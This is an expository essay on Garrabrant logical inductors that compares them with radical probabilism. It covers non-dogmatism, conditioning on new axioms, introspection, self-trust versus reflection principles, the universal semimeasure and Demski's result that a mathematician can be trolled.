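The theorem also partly resolves the difficulty with Savage's proposal that credence should match how often similar claims are true. Claims count as similar here if they belong to the same efficiently written list and no admissible weighting can separate the likelier ones from the rest. If the digits are pseudorandom, a reasoner who is 99% sure of a 9 at every late position therefore fails the criterion, though one who makes this mistake about just one digit may still pass.

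### Claims that no proof will settle

The non-dogmatism theorem guarantees that P∞(φ) < 1 if the theory does not prove φ, and that P∞(φ) > 0 if the theory does not refute φ. A sentence that the theory leaves open therefore has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses the trader described earlier, which buys another share as the price falls through 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

The program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 shows how this fits with provability induction. An inductor promptly becomes nearly certain that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on each large input. But its price for the general claim that the program does so on every input settles below $1, because the theory does not prove that claim.

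When a theory has infinitely many axioms, positive credence in each does not guarantee positive credence in the whole theory. If a reasoner gave each axiom a credence of 1/2 and treated them as independent, its credence in the first n together would be 2^-n, which tends to zero. A stronger theorem shows that a Garrabrant inductor avoids this if a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with the theory behind the deductive process. The limiting price of the first n axioms together then stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. An inductor that starts from pure logic therefore has a positive limiting credence that all the axioms of standard set theory are true, provided that they are consistent.

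These theorems constrain only limiting prices, and the lower bounds they set may be tiny, especially for a sentence that only a long program can produce. On any given day, an inductor may still give an open question a price of exactly zero, as LIA does for every sentence outside the trading firm's order.

This breaks Cromwell's rule, which forbids credences of 0 and 1 except in logical falsehoods and truths, because an agent that updates by conditioning can never move away from them. A Garrabrant inductor can move away from them, so it only needs to avoid getting stuck at 0 or 1. In this respect it has more freedom than Jeffrey's agent, which Demski says can change its credences in almost any way but cannot raise one from zero.

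### Conditioning on new axioms

Non-dogmatism also makes it possible to condition on open questions, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, since the ratio formula requires a positive credence in the proposition being added. For an inductor, they define

Pn(φ | ψ) = Pn(φ and ψ) / Pn(ψ)

when this is less than 1, and set it to 1 otherwise. The cap is necessary because early prices can be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" cost 12 cents on day 17 and ψ cost one cent, the ratio would be 1,200%.

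By the closure theorem, these conditional prices form a Garrabrant inductor for the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. The proof uses traders that place conditional bets like the first one in David Lewis's argument. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30, so that φ costs 60 cents in the conditional market. Instead of buying φ there, a trader can buy one share of "φ and ψ" and sell 0.6 shares of ψ in the original market, at no net cost.

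| World | Value of the trade |
|---|---|
| ψ and φ both true | $0.40 |
| ψ true, φ false | −$0.60 |
| ψ false | $0 |

If ψ is true, this is the same as buying φ for 60 cents, and if ψ is false, the trader neither gains nor loses. A trader that could exploit the conditional market could therefore exploit the original one too. The theorem also allows an infinite list of new axioms, with the prices on day n conditioned on the first n. So we can get an inductor for Peano arithmetic by conditioning an inductor for pure logic on more of the axioms each day.

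The theorem preserves Bayes's rule as one operation among others, but it does not show that an inductor conditions on what the deductive process proves. In the toy market, a proof of φ raised the price of φ from 60 to only about 66 cents, whereas conditioning on φ would have raised it to $1 at once. Learning also continues after conditioning, because the conditional prices keep changing as the inductor computes.

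### What radical probabilism had asked for

Several of these theorems have counterparts in radical probabilism, but the two frameworks often require different things.

| Property | Radical probabilism | Garrabrant induction |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Required at every moment | Exact in the limit, and learned earlier for relations that a program can list |
| Convergence | The agent is certain its credences will settle | The price of every sentence settles |
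| Conditioning | Correct when the evidence is certain and rigidity holds | Turns one inductor into another with more axioms |
| Doubt about unproved claims | An attitude, mainly towards observations | A theorem about limiting prices |
| Learning theorems before their proofs | No counterpart | Guaranteed for efficient lists |
| Matching the frequency of unpredictable truths | No counterpart for logical claims | Guaranteed for pseudorandom lists |

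The last two are new because Jeffrey required coherence at every moment, which leaves no theorems to anticipate if it covers all of logic.

Demski presents calibration and convergence as properties that radical probabilism requires and conditioning does not provide. He thinks these requirements make Jeffrey's theory more demanding than a view on which the agent simply conditions on evidence that an onlooker cannot see. But his proof of convergence comes from logical induction, and he is unsure whether calibration holds in other versions of radical probabilism. In Skyrms's version, an agent is certain that its credences will converge, but so is any Bayesian, and by Dawid's theorem Bayesians are just as certain that they will be calibrated.

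Demski's claim therefore fits Garrabrant induction much better than it fits Jeffrey's own theory, which forbids only sure losses.

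## What a Garrabrant inductor believes about its own beliefs

A program computes a Garrabrant inductor's prices, so facts about those prices are mathematical facts. If the theory behind the deductive process can describe programs, as Peano arithmetic can, then the inductor also assigns a price to sentences such as "the price of φ on day 500 is above 70 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove a series of theorems about the inductor's beliefs in such sentences, first those about its present prices and then those about its future ones.

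### Knowing today's prices

An inductor doesn't automatically get these sentences right. LIA treats a sentence about the price of φ as just another string of symbols, so it never looks up that price when pricing the sentence. But traders can use the price of φ to bet on the sentence, and the inductor learns the connection from their bets.

The introspection theorem covers any efficiently written list of sentences φ1, φ2, φ3, ... and any lower and upper bounds an and bn, which may vary continuously with the prices. Take any positive margins δn that tend to 0 and are efficient to compute. Then there are errors εn, also tending to 0, such that on every day n:

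- If Pn(φn) is between an + δn and bn − δn, then Pn("an < Pn(φn) < bn") > 1 − εn.
- If Pn(φn) is outside the range from an − δn to bn + δn, then Pn("an < Pn(φn) < bn") < εn.

For example, suppose the bounds are 70 and 90 cents and n is large. If the price of φn is 80 cents, the inductor is nearly certain that the price is between the bounds. If the price is 60 cents, the inductor is nearly certain that the price is outside them. If the price is within the margin around 70 cents, the theorem guarantees nothing.

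The margins are necessary because traders must be continuous. A trader that wants to buy "the price of φn is above 70 cents" only when it is true has to phase in its order with a continuous threshold of width δ:

- Indδ(x > y) = 0 if x is at most y.
- Indδ(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if x is between y and y + δ.
- Indδ(x > y) = 1 if x is above y + δ.

A threshold at 50 cents with a width of two cents gives 0 at 49 cents, 0.25 at 50.5 cents and 1 at 52 cents or more. Because this number is positive only when the price is above 50 cents, a trader that multiplies its orders by it never buys a false sentence saying that the price is above 50 cents. The trader would exploit any inductor that kept underpricing the true ones.

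The theorem also applies to the inductor's prices for sentences about its own prices. The sentences "the price of φn is above 70 cents" form an efficiently written list, so the inductor also learns whether its prices for them are above 90 cents, and so on. This partly answers the question of where Hintikka's chain of knowing that one knows should stop. An inductor eventually gets each level right, but the theorem doesn't give a day by which it gets all of them right.

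### A sentence about its own price

The self-referential sentences described earlier were true exactly if their own price was below 50 cents. More generally, for any rational p between 0 and 1, let χn be a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below p. The paradox resistance theorem states that

Pn(χn) → p as n → ∞

Suppose p is 0.8. If χn costs 70 cents on day n, the sentence is true, and a trader that buys a share gains 30 cents. If it costs 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader that sells a share gains 90 cents. If the price were at least some fixed distance from 80 cents on infinitely many days, one of these traders would exploit the market.

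The exact price on day n still matters, because χn is true if the price is even slightly below 80 cents. By the recurring unbiasedness theorem, the proportion of true sentences on the list comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. Whenever it does, the price has been just below 80 cents on about four out of five days so far. No efficient trader can profit by predicting which days these will be.

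Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a case in which a friend with a precise brain scanner asks someone how likely this claim is to be true: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80%." If the person grows confident that the claim is true, they have reason to doubt it, because their credence may then be too high for it to hold. Growing confident that it is false gives them reason to believe it. Their credence should end up so close to 80% that they can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that threshold.

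These sentences also show why the introspection theorem needs its margins. Without them, the theorem would imply that the inductor is nearly certain of either "the price of χn is below p" or its negation. But that sentence is equivalent to χn, so its price also tends to p, not to 0 or 1.

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 paper by Paul Christiano and three colleagues, avoids the paradox in a similar way. It proves that a coherent probability assignment can satisfy a reflection principle about itself. If the assignment gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, it gives probability 1 to the statement that it does so. It must give a sentence like χ a probability of exactly p. It is then certain that this probability is within any given margin of p, but uncertain whether it is below p. The principle holds exactly, not just in the limit, but no program can compute an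 assignment that satisfies it. The principle also concerns a single, fixed set of probabilities, so it doesn't cover trust in future beliefs.

### Expecting no change on average

An inductor's beliefs about a future price include an expected value. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the price of φ on day 500, that the theory can prove has exactly one value. The usual way to compute an expected value multiplies each possible value by its probability. But an inductor that has not yet learned that X has only one value may give high prices to several values at once, and its average could then exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by defining the expectation on day n as

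En(X) = (1/n) × [Pn("X > 0") + Pn("X > 1/n") + ... + Pn("X > (n − 1)/n")]

For example, if the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" on day 4 are $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents, the expectation is their average, 2.40/4 = 0.6. The expectation can never exceed 1 because no price exceeds $1.

In the long run, an inductor's expectation of its current price matches that price:

Pn(φn) ≈ En("Pn(φn)")

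Here ≈ means that the difference tends to 0 as n grows. The same holds for expectations of any efficiently written list of quantities, so En(Xn) ≈ En("En(Xn)").

For beliefs about the future, the theorems need a deferral function f, which assigns each day n a later day f(n). A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), which allows functions such as n + 1, n² and 2^n. This gives a trader enough time to work out, when day f(n) arrives, that it is the day for checking the nth item. Write m for f(n). The expected future expectations theorem states that

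En(Xn) ≈ En("Em(Xn)")

Applied to a quantity that is 1 if φn is true and 0 if it is false, this gives the theorem of no expected net update:

Pn(φn) ≈ En("Pm(φn)")

This is the martingale property for an agent that learns by computing. Suppose φn is the claim that an unpredictable digit of pi is a 7, and the deductive process will find the digit long before day m. On day n, the price of φn is about ten cents. The inductor expects the price on day m to be close to $1 with probability 10% and close to zero with probability 90%, so its expected value for that price is also about ten cents.

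The proof first applies the result about current prices on day m, when the inductor's price for φn matches its expectation of that price. It then uses the preemptive learning theorem. Roughly, if every sentence on a list will reach a certain price on or after the day its turn comes, the inductor learns to price each sentence at least that high when its turn comes. The same holds for expectations, so two quantities that will match on day m must already nearly match on day n. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper one on day n, sell the more expensive one, and reverse both trades on day m, as in the betting argument for the martingale property.

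### Trusting a later price

An agent can satisfy the martingale property and still distrust its future beliefs, like the juror swayed by closing speeches. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, a reasoner that has credence 0.5 in φ and is confident it will have time to compute whether φ is true. It expects to move to credence 0 if φ is true and to credence 1 if φ is false. Its expected future credence is still 0.5, as the martingale property requires.

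A stronger theorem rules this out in the long run. Let wm be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the inductor's prices up to day m, according to an efficiently computable rule. Then

En("Xn · wm") ≈ En("Em(Xn) · wm")

If the weight is always 1, this is the theorem about expected future expectations. But the weight can also pick out particular future beliefs. For the reasoner that reacts insanely, let X be 1 if φ is true and 0 if false, and let the weight be 0 when the later price of φ is below 70 cents, 1 when it is above 71 cents, and rise steadily in between. The left side is 0, because the later price is high only if φ is false. The right side is 0.5, because the reasoner gives a probability of 0.5 to having a later price of $1. An inductor cannot keep making this mistake on an efficiently written list of sentences.

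The self-trust theorem follows from this one by choosing the weight In = Indδn(Pm(φn) > pn), where δn is an efficiently computable width and pn is a threshold that may depend on the prices so far. Whenever the weight is above 0, the later price is above pn. Therefore

En("1(φn) · In") ≳ pn · En("In")

where 1(φn) is 1 if φn is true and 0 if it is false. The symbol ≳ means that the left side may be smaller than the right, but only by an amount that tends to 0. Dividing both sides by En("In") gives a looser reading. If the inductor supposes that its later credence in φn will be above pn, its present credence on that supposition is at least about pn.

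The juror fails this test. She assigns probability 0.5 to ending up at 0.9, but on that supposition her present credence in guilt is only 0.6. With a threshold of 0.85 and a narrow width, the left side is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the right side is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425.

The division is only informative if the inductor thinks the later price has a reasonable chance of exceeding the threshold. If it gives this a probability of 0.001, then both sides are at most 0.001, and an error of 0.001 makes the theorem compatible with any conditional credence. The permitted error shrinks as n grows, but the probability of exceeding the threshold may shrink just as fast.

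A sufficiently strong, consistent formal theory cannot have the corresponding kind of self-trust. It would have to prove, for every sentence φ, that if it proves φ then φ is true. When φ is a contradiction, the theory would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

An inductor can come closer because it can be confident without proof. Suppose the theory is consistent, and let g be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for large n, the inductor is nearly certain on day n that no proof of a contradiction in the theory has g(n) or fewer symbols. But by the non-dogmatism theorem, its price for the claim that the theory is consistent converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1.

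### Why exact reflection fails

The threshold in the self-trust theorem has to be continuous, and convenience for traders is not the only reason. Let λn be a sentence that is true exactly if its price on day m is below 50 cents. The reflection principle requires the credence in λn, given that its price on day m will be x, to equal x.

| Supposed price of λn on day m | Credence in λn that reflection requires | Correct credence in λn |
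|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 0.4 | 1 |
| 49.99 cents | 0.4999 | 1 |
| 50 cents | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60 cents | 0.6 | 0 |

The last two columns differ for every x, because the sentence is certainly true if x is below 0.5 and certainly false otherwise. So no coherent agent that understands this sentence can satisfy the reflection principle for it, even with unlimited computing power. A version of self-trust with a sharp threshold fails too. It would require a credence of at least 0.5 given that the later price is at least 50 cents, but the credence should then be 0.

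This disagreement does not mean that the later reasoner has made a mistake. The earlier reasoner can do better on this one question because the supposition gives it the exact later price, which the later reasoner could not use when setting that price. Garrabrant and colleagues show that inductors do the same, since the price on day n of "λn is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" tends to 0.

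A continuous threshold removes the contradiction. Suppose the inductor assigns equal probability to a later price of 49.99 cents and one of 50.01 cents. Its beliefs reflect that λn is true in the first case and false in the second.

| | Sharp threshold at 50 cents | Continuous threshold at 50 cents, one cent wide |
|---|---|---|
| Weight if the later price is 49.99 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Weight if the later price is 50.01 cents | 1 | 0.01 |
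| Expected value of truth times weight | 0 | 0 |
| Half the expected weight | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

Self-trust requires the third row to be at least as large as the fourth, up to a vanishing error. The sharp threshold falls short by 0.25, and this gap doesn't shrink as the two prices move closer to 50 cents. The continuous threshold falls short by only 0.0025, and its gap tends to 0 because a trader on day m can sell λn in proportion to the same weight and gain at least 50 cents per share. To avoid being exploited, the inductor must move the later price toward 50 cents fast enough that the weight vanishes, even though the width is also shrinking.

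If the threshold is instead continuous and set at 49 cents, nearly all the weight is split equally between a case where λn is true and one where it is false, so the credence is about half, as self-trust requires. An inductor that supposes its later credence will be exactly 0.5 is therefore nearly certain that λn is false, but if it supposes only that this credence will be very close to 0.5, its credence in λn is roughly 0.5.

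| | Reflection principle | Martingale property | Self-trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent supposes | Its exact future credence | Nothing | Its future credence is above p, with a continuous threshold |
| What the principle requires | Credence equal to the future credence | Credence equal to the expected future credence | Credence of at least about p |
| Exact or in the limit | Exact | Exact for a coherent agent, in the limit for an inductor | In the limit |
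| Which sentences | Every sentence, but impossible for some that mention the future credence | Every sentence for a coherent agent, efficiently written lists for an inductor | Efficiently written lists |

Van Fraassen treated reflection as a requirement of rationality. The inductor's versions of it follow from the ban on exploitation. They assume that the inductor will keep following its algorithm, so they don't cover an agent that expects to take Christensen's drug.

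### Trust principles in philosophy

Philosophers have found the same problem with reflection without using self-referential sentences. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask what it means to defer to an expert. The expert can be a better informed person, the objective chances, or the credences one will have after learning something. They call an expert modest if it is uncertain what its own credences are.

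Suppose either a or b is true, and an expert has credence 0.7 in a if a is true and 0.4 in a if b is true. Anyone who knows this and learns that the expert's credence is 0.7 can infer that a is true, but Reflection requires them to adopt a credence of 0.7 in a. As with λn, the expert's credence is itself information that the expert didn't have. An inductor on day m is modest in this sense about λn, because it is unsure whether its own price is above or below 50 cents.

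One repair, which Adam Elga and others have defended, is to adopt the credences that the expert would have after also learning what their own credences were:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ)

Here π is the deferring person's credence function, P is the expert's, and ρ is one of the functions P might be. This principle, New Reflection, handles λn well. A later reasoner that learned λn's price was 50.01 cents would also conclude that λn was false.

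But Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection is far too weak. Suppose the expert's credence in a is 0.2 if a is true and 0.8 if it is false, while the person deferring to them starts at 0.5. If the expert learned their own credence in a, they could work out whether a was true, so New Reflection holds. The martingale property holds too, since the average of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5. Yet the expert always favors the wrong answer. This expert is a milder version of the reasoner who expected to react insanely.

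Simple Trust excludes such experts:

π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t

Simple Trust resembles self-trust, but it concerns an expert instead of the future self and uses a sharp threshold instead of a continuous one. In the last example, a is certainly false if the expert's credence in a is at least 0.8, so Simple Trust fails. Because its threshold is sharp, it also fails for a sentence like λn. Self-trust can therefore be seen as a version of Simple Trust for agents that can form sentences about the credences they are supposed to trust.

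Dorst and colleagues discuss a 2019 theorem of Levinstein's, which says that having Simple Trust in an expert about q is equivalent to expecting the expert's credence in q to be at least as accurate as one's own on every standard measure. This is close to what Garrabrant and colleagues wanted from self-trust, namely that a good reasoner should expect its beliefs to be more accurate after thinking longer about a hard problem.

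Someone who trusts an expert about propositions may still not want the expert to make decisions for them. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities, to which a person assigns credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet would gain 29 in the first case, lose 3 in the second and lose 13 in the third. The person expects to lose 0.26, but the expert would take the bet under any of the three credence functions the expert might have. The person therefore would rather not let the expert decide, despite satisfying Simple Trust and even a version of it for conditional credences.

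Dorst and colleagues therefore propose Total Trust, which extends the threshold principle from propositions to every quantity X:

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Total Trust requires that when a person supposes the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the person's own estimate of X, given that supposition, is at least t too. Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to preferring, in every possible decision, to let the expert's credences determine the choice. The weighted theorem for inductors has a similar consequence, because it covers expectations of quantities as well as prices of sentences. But the proof by Dorst and colleagues concerns coherent credences over finitely many possibilities, so it does not by itself show that an inductor should let its later self make its decisions.

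Total Trust also doesn't imply the martingale property. Suppose an expert's credence in a is 0.9 if a is true and 0.2 if it is false. A person whose credence in a is 0.5 should trust this expert, because the expert is closer to the truth in both cases. But the person expects the expert's credence to be 0.55 on average. If the expert is the person's future self, a bookmaker can use the usual argument to guarantee a gain of five cents.

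Dorst and colleagues respond that this Dutch book relies on a later bet whose price depends on what the person comes to believe. They prove that if the bookmaker must fix all the options in advance, including the option not to bet, a guaranteed loss is possible exactly when Total Trust fails. They are inclined to doubt that the first kind of Dutch book reveals irrationality, but they say the issue deserves more discussion. An inductor has to resist both kinds in the long run, because its traders can trade again at whatever prices it later sets.

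*Local Trust*, an essay based on the same work, shows that threshold trust can differ from reflection even if the expert knows their own credences. In its example, someone has these beliefs about a weather forecaster named Alice:

| Alice's credence in rain | Probability that she has this credence | Credence in rain, given hers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 2/5 | 0.25 |
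| 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

The person's overall credence in rain is 0.4. If they learn that Alice's credence is at least 0.75, they should move to exactly 0.75, because the cases in which she is certain offset her overconfidence in the others. They would rather bet on rain using her credences than their own current one, but they would do even better by correcting her 0.75 to 0.7.

An inductor cannot regularly regard its later self as it would regard Alice. The self-trust theorem alone might allow this, but the weighted theorem allows a weight that selects only later prices within about a cent of 75 cents. Conditional on the later price being in that range, the inductor's present credence must also be within about 0.01 of 0.75 in the long run, provided that such prices remain reasonably likely. For ordinary sentences, this is very close to the reflection principle, leaving out only distinctions too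 fine for a continuous weight to capture.

### What self-trust leaves out

An inductor's trust in its later beliefs is not evidence that those beliefs are reliable. For example, a reasoner might be 99% sure that each remote digit of pi is a 9, know this about itself, and plan never to change. It would satisfy the martingale property. It would also satisfy self-trust for these sentences, because its present credence is 0.99 conditional on its later credence being above 0.95. Its present and later beliefs agree, but both are wrong about nine times out of ten.

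The theorem about pseudorandom lists rules out this reasoner, but self-trust doesn't. An inductor's confidence in its future self is therefore justified in the long run by theorems about accuracy, not by the confidence itself.

Like an inductor's other guarantees, these theorems hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes. Even on day 1,000,000, an inductor might expect its later prices to be systematically wrong, or trust later prices that are much worse than its present ones. Someone who knows only that a program is a Garrabrant inductor therefore can't tell whether its opinion of its future beliefs is reliable yet.

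The theorems also apply only to later prices in the same market. The proof relies on a trader buying φn on day n and selling it on day m at the price it was betting on. If a different inductor sets that price, the trader cannot sell at it and may have to wait for the deductive process to settle φn.

That never happens for a sentence that the theory leaves open. Two inductors over the same theory may settle on prices of 30 and 60 cents for such a sentence, and each may know the other's price without being exploitable. The first could fully trust its own later prices and still give the sentence a credence of 0.3, given that the second will give it 0.6. An agent that hands its work to a successor with a different algorithm would therefore need some other reason to trust the successor.

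## Whether these agents really lack a prior

Two inductors over the same theory can settle on 30 and 60 cents for a sentence the theory leaves open, just because they were built differently. This disagreement resembles one between two Bayesians with different priors, so each framework may have moved the prior somewhere less visible instead of removing it.

### Redescribing a change as conditioning

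Any change of credence that raises nothing from zero can be redescribed as a Jeffrey update, and in "Updating Subjective Probability" (1982), Diaconis and Zabell proved a similar result for conditioning. Suppose an agent moves from credences P to credences P′ without learning any proposition it had a credence in. An onlooker can try to add a new proposition E to the agent's stock and extend P to cover it, so that conditioning on E gives P′. This works exactly when there is some number B such that, for every possibility ω,

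P′(ω) ≤ B × P(ω)

The condition is necessary because conditioning on E never multiplies a credence by more than 1/P(E). Jeffrey's cloth example shows how to construct E when the condition holds. The credence in green rises the most, by a factor of 7/3, so the onlooker can give E a credence of 3/7.

| Colour | Before the glimpse | After | Probability of E, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
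| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If there are finitely many possibilities and no credence rises from zero, some B always exists, but with infinitely many possibilities there may be none. For example, an agent could start with credence 2/3^n in each whole number n from 1 upwards and then move to 1/2^n. Its credence in n grows by a factor of (3/2)^n / 2, which has no upper limit as n increases, so no E could have produced the change.

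Demski calls this picture "Bayes with a side channel", because the agent conditions on evidence that reaches it by a route the onlooker can't see. But finding a suitable E doesn't justify the change in credences, since the same table would describe a blow to the head that moved the observer's credences in the same way. The onlooker worked out the last column from the credences it is supposed to explain, and halving every number in that column would fit them equally well.

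The redescription becomes a real test when it must cover every credence the agent might move to, not just the one it adopted. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) proves that a single larger space can represent all of an agent's possible shifts as conditioning exactly when the agent's prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. If no such weights exist, Huttegger takes this as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that no learning event supports the shift.

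The juror who expects the closing speeches to move her credence from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 passes this test, since 0.5 is the average of the two. She fails it if the possibilities also specify which credence she will end up with, assuming that she will then know her own credence.

| Possibility | Credence now | Credence if she moves to 0.9 | Credence if she moves to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty, and she ends at 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
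| Innocent, and she ends at 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Guilty, and she ends at 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Innocent, and she ends at 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |

The first row needs a weight of 1/3 on the second-to-last column, and the second row needs a weight of 2. So whether her change of mind "could have been conditioning" depends on how much of her opinion the onlooker chooses to model.

David Lewis thought that an ideal agent would always condition, and that Jeffrey's rule was advice for fallible people. Huttegger thinks the theorem softens this contrast, because a Jeffrey updater who passes the test has an ideal counterpart who conditions. Skyrms described a machine in which the counterpart might be real. Its engineer sees credences shift without any proposition to explain the shifts, while the machine code underneath conditions on propositions that the engineer can't read. In that machine,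 a prior really would produce the changes. The theorem shows when such a mechanism is possible, but we would have to look inside a given agent to find out whether it contains one.

None of this applies directly to a Garrabrant inductor, because the theorem concerns coherent credences and an inductor's prices on a given day may be incoherent. Its prices can also rise from zero, which is impossible under conditioning. This happens when LIA first trades a sentence it had been ignoring.

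### Weights on traders

A different objection applies to inductors. LIA has no random step, so its program and its deductive process determine every price it will ever set. Someone with enough time could write out the full table of prices on the first day, as they could for a Bayesian.

In that sense, though, the starting state of any deterministic program fixes its beliefs, even if the program just reads its credences off an arbitrary list. A Bayesian prior has a more specific role, because it is a set of credences and every later credence is a ratio of those. LIA's first prices don't have this role, since LIA would still be an inductor if its prices were nonsense on finitely many days.

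The weights that LIA's trading firm gives to its traders are the part of the algorithm that most resembles a prior. In a Bayesian mixture, the weights belong to hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation, and its weight grows or shrinks according to the probability it gave to what happened. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a trader doesn't have to assign probabilities to everything. The trader that compared φ with "not not φ", for example, did not need the meaning of φ. It read the prices that all the traders together had produced and corrected one flaw in them.

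The list also need not include the truth. The Bayesian with two false hypotheses about a fair coin needed a third to stop swinging between them. A market instead needs a trader who profits from the swings, which the trader can do without any opinion about the coin. Such a trader is usually easier to supply than a correct description of the world.

The choice of weights still affects how soon LIA learns from a given trader and, as in the toy market, the price at which the traders' orders cancel. These effects disappear in the limit for sentences that the theory eventually settles, but they need not disappear for sentences it leaves open.

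Garrabrant and colleagues do prove one constraint on the limiting prices of open sentences. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, under a particular way of encoding programs. Then for every inductor there is a positive constant C such that, if the theory doesn't refute φ,

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ))

and, if the theory doesn't prove φ, its limiting price is at most 1 minus the same amount. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the guaranteed distance from 0 and 1. Bayesians who favour simple hypotheses usually build that preference into the prior. Here a weak version of it follows from the ban on exploitation, but C can be minute, and two inductors can satisfy the bound while disagreeing about almost every open question. On those questions the inductor has something that does much of a prior's work, and subjective Bayesians would recognise the problem of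 choosing it.

### The universal semimeasure

A Bayesian could also blame the earlier failures on narrow priors and propose a much broader one. The standard candidate comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. If a universal computer is given an endless series of coin tosses as its program, M(σ) is the probability that its output begins with the bit string σ. M is called a universal semimeasure. It is "semi" because some programs stop printing, so M(σ0) and M(σ1) can add up to less than M(σ).

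M gives positive probability to every computable sequence, and more to those with shorter programs. Laplace's rule fails on Jeffrey's coin, whose runs keep getting five times longer, but M would learn the pattern because a short program prints it. M predicts at least as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error. But M is not computable, and a program can only approach its values from below.

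To compare M with an inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on, about which the theory is silent, and let them stand for the bits of an unknown sequence. The string 01101 becomes the sentence "not b1, and b2, and b3, and not b4, and b5". They prove that for some positive constant C, every string σ satisfies

P∞(σ) > C × M(σ)

If C were 1/1,000, the limiting prices P∞ would always give the observed sequence at least a thousandth of the probability M gives it, however long the sequence became. The reverse bound fails because, for any constant, however large, P∞ gives some string more than that many times the probability M gives it.

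The difference appears when the bits encode arithmetic, with the nth bit recording whether the nth sentence on a fixed list of arithmetical sentences is true. An inductor's limiting prices give positive probability to the set of all sequences that complete Peano arithmetic consistently. M gives that set probability zero, because no machine supplied with random bits has a positive chance of printing such a completion. *The Two Update Problem Part 2* gives a short argument for a simpler claim, that no machine is guaranteed to print a consistent assignment whatever random bits it receives. Such a machine, fed only 1s, would be an ordinary program that decides every arithmetical sentence consistently, and no such program exists.

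This defeats an otherwise attractive plan, which is to start with M and condition it on one more axiom of arithmetic each day. The credence in φ after n axioms would be

M(φ and the first n axioms) / M(the first n axioms)

The denominator tends to zero, so the numerator does too, and their ratio need not converge. Bayes's theorem gives no answer in the limit, because the agent would be conditioning on something with probability zero. *The Two Update Problem Part 2* also considers replacing ordinary programs with programs that can consult a halting oracle, a device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. These could produce consistent assignments with positive probability, but then no ordinary computer could approximate the result. An inductor keeps the denominator from tending to zero, because its limiting price for the first n axioms together stays above a fixed positive number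 as n grows.

So the broadest familiar prior is a poor starting point for learning logic. But the same theorems partly support the Bayesian, because P∞ is a coherent probability assignment, and an agent that had it could condition on observed bits and predict about as well as M or better. Computing P∞ takes unlimited time, however, so an inductor can only approach this prior, not start from it. The theorems about M also concern limiting prices and don't establish how well the prices on any finite day would predict.

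### Trolling a mathematician

Other Bayesians look for a prior that a computer can use. Such a prior can't be certain of every theorem from the start, so the agent would condition on theorems as they are proved. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* includes a proof, due mainly to Garrabrant, that others can manipulate this agent if its prior is computable, respects truth tables and gives no theorem a credence of zero. Someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can push the agent's credence in any sentence as high or as low as they like without saying anything false, provided that credence starts strictly between 0 and 1.

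To lower it, they proceed as follows:

1. Find a theorem t to which the agent gives a credence of at most 1/2 on the supposition that x is true. There must be one. Otherwise a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by checking whether this conditional credence exceeds 1/2, and no program can separate them.
2. Reveal that x implies t. This is a theorem, because t is.
3. The agent rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which hold at least half of its credence in x. It loses none of its credence in "not x", so the odds on x fall by at least half.
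4. Repeat with a new t.

Starting from even odds, ten rounds bring the credence in x below 0.1%, even if x is a theorem whose proof has not appeared yet. A similar trick raises the credence, so alternating the two can make it swing up and down forever.

A single step of this kind can be reasonable. The axiom of choice implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled as two balls of the original size, and someone who learns this may well trust the axiom less. But the agent never runs out of such surprises. Demski worried less about a malicious teacher than about mathematicians misleading themselves by the order in which they look for proofs. An inductor's prices converge regardless of the order in which its deductive process proves theorems.

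*An Untrollable Mathematician*, by Demski, describes a prior found by Sam Eisenstat that escapes the theorem. Let μ be a probability distribution that gives every sentence a positive chance of selection. The agent imagines nature drawing sentences from μ one at a time and announcing each one unless truth tables alone show that it contradicts earlier announcements. The agent's credence in a sentence is the probability that nature will eventually announce it. When a sentence S is proved at step n, the agent conditions on "the nth announcement is S" instead of on S itself.

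As long as the announcements haven't settled x, nature might announce x next, so the credence in x can't fall below μ(x). Nature might also announce "not x" next, so the credence can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). Learning that x implies t lowers the credence in x, because nature might now announce "not t" first and rule out x, but no number of these implications can lower it below μ(x).

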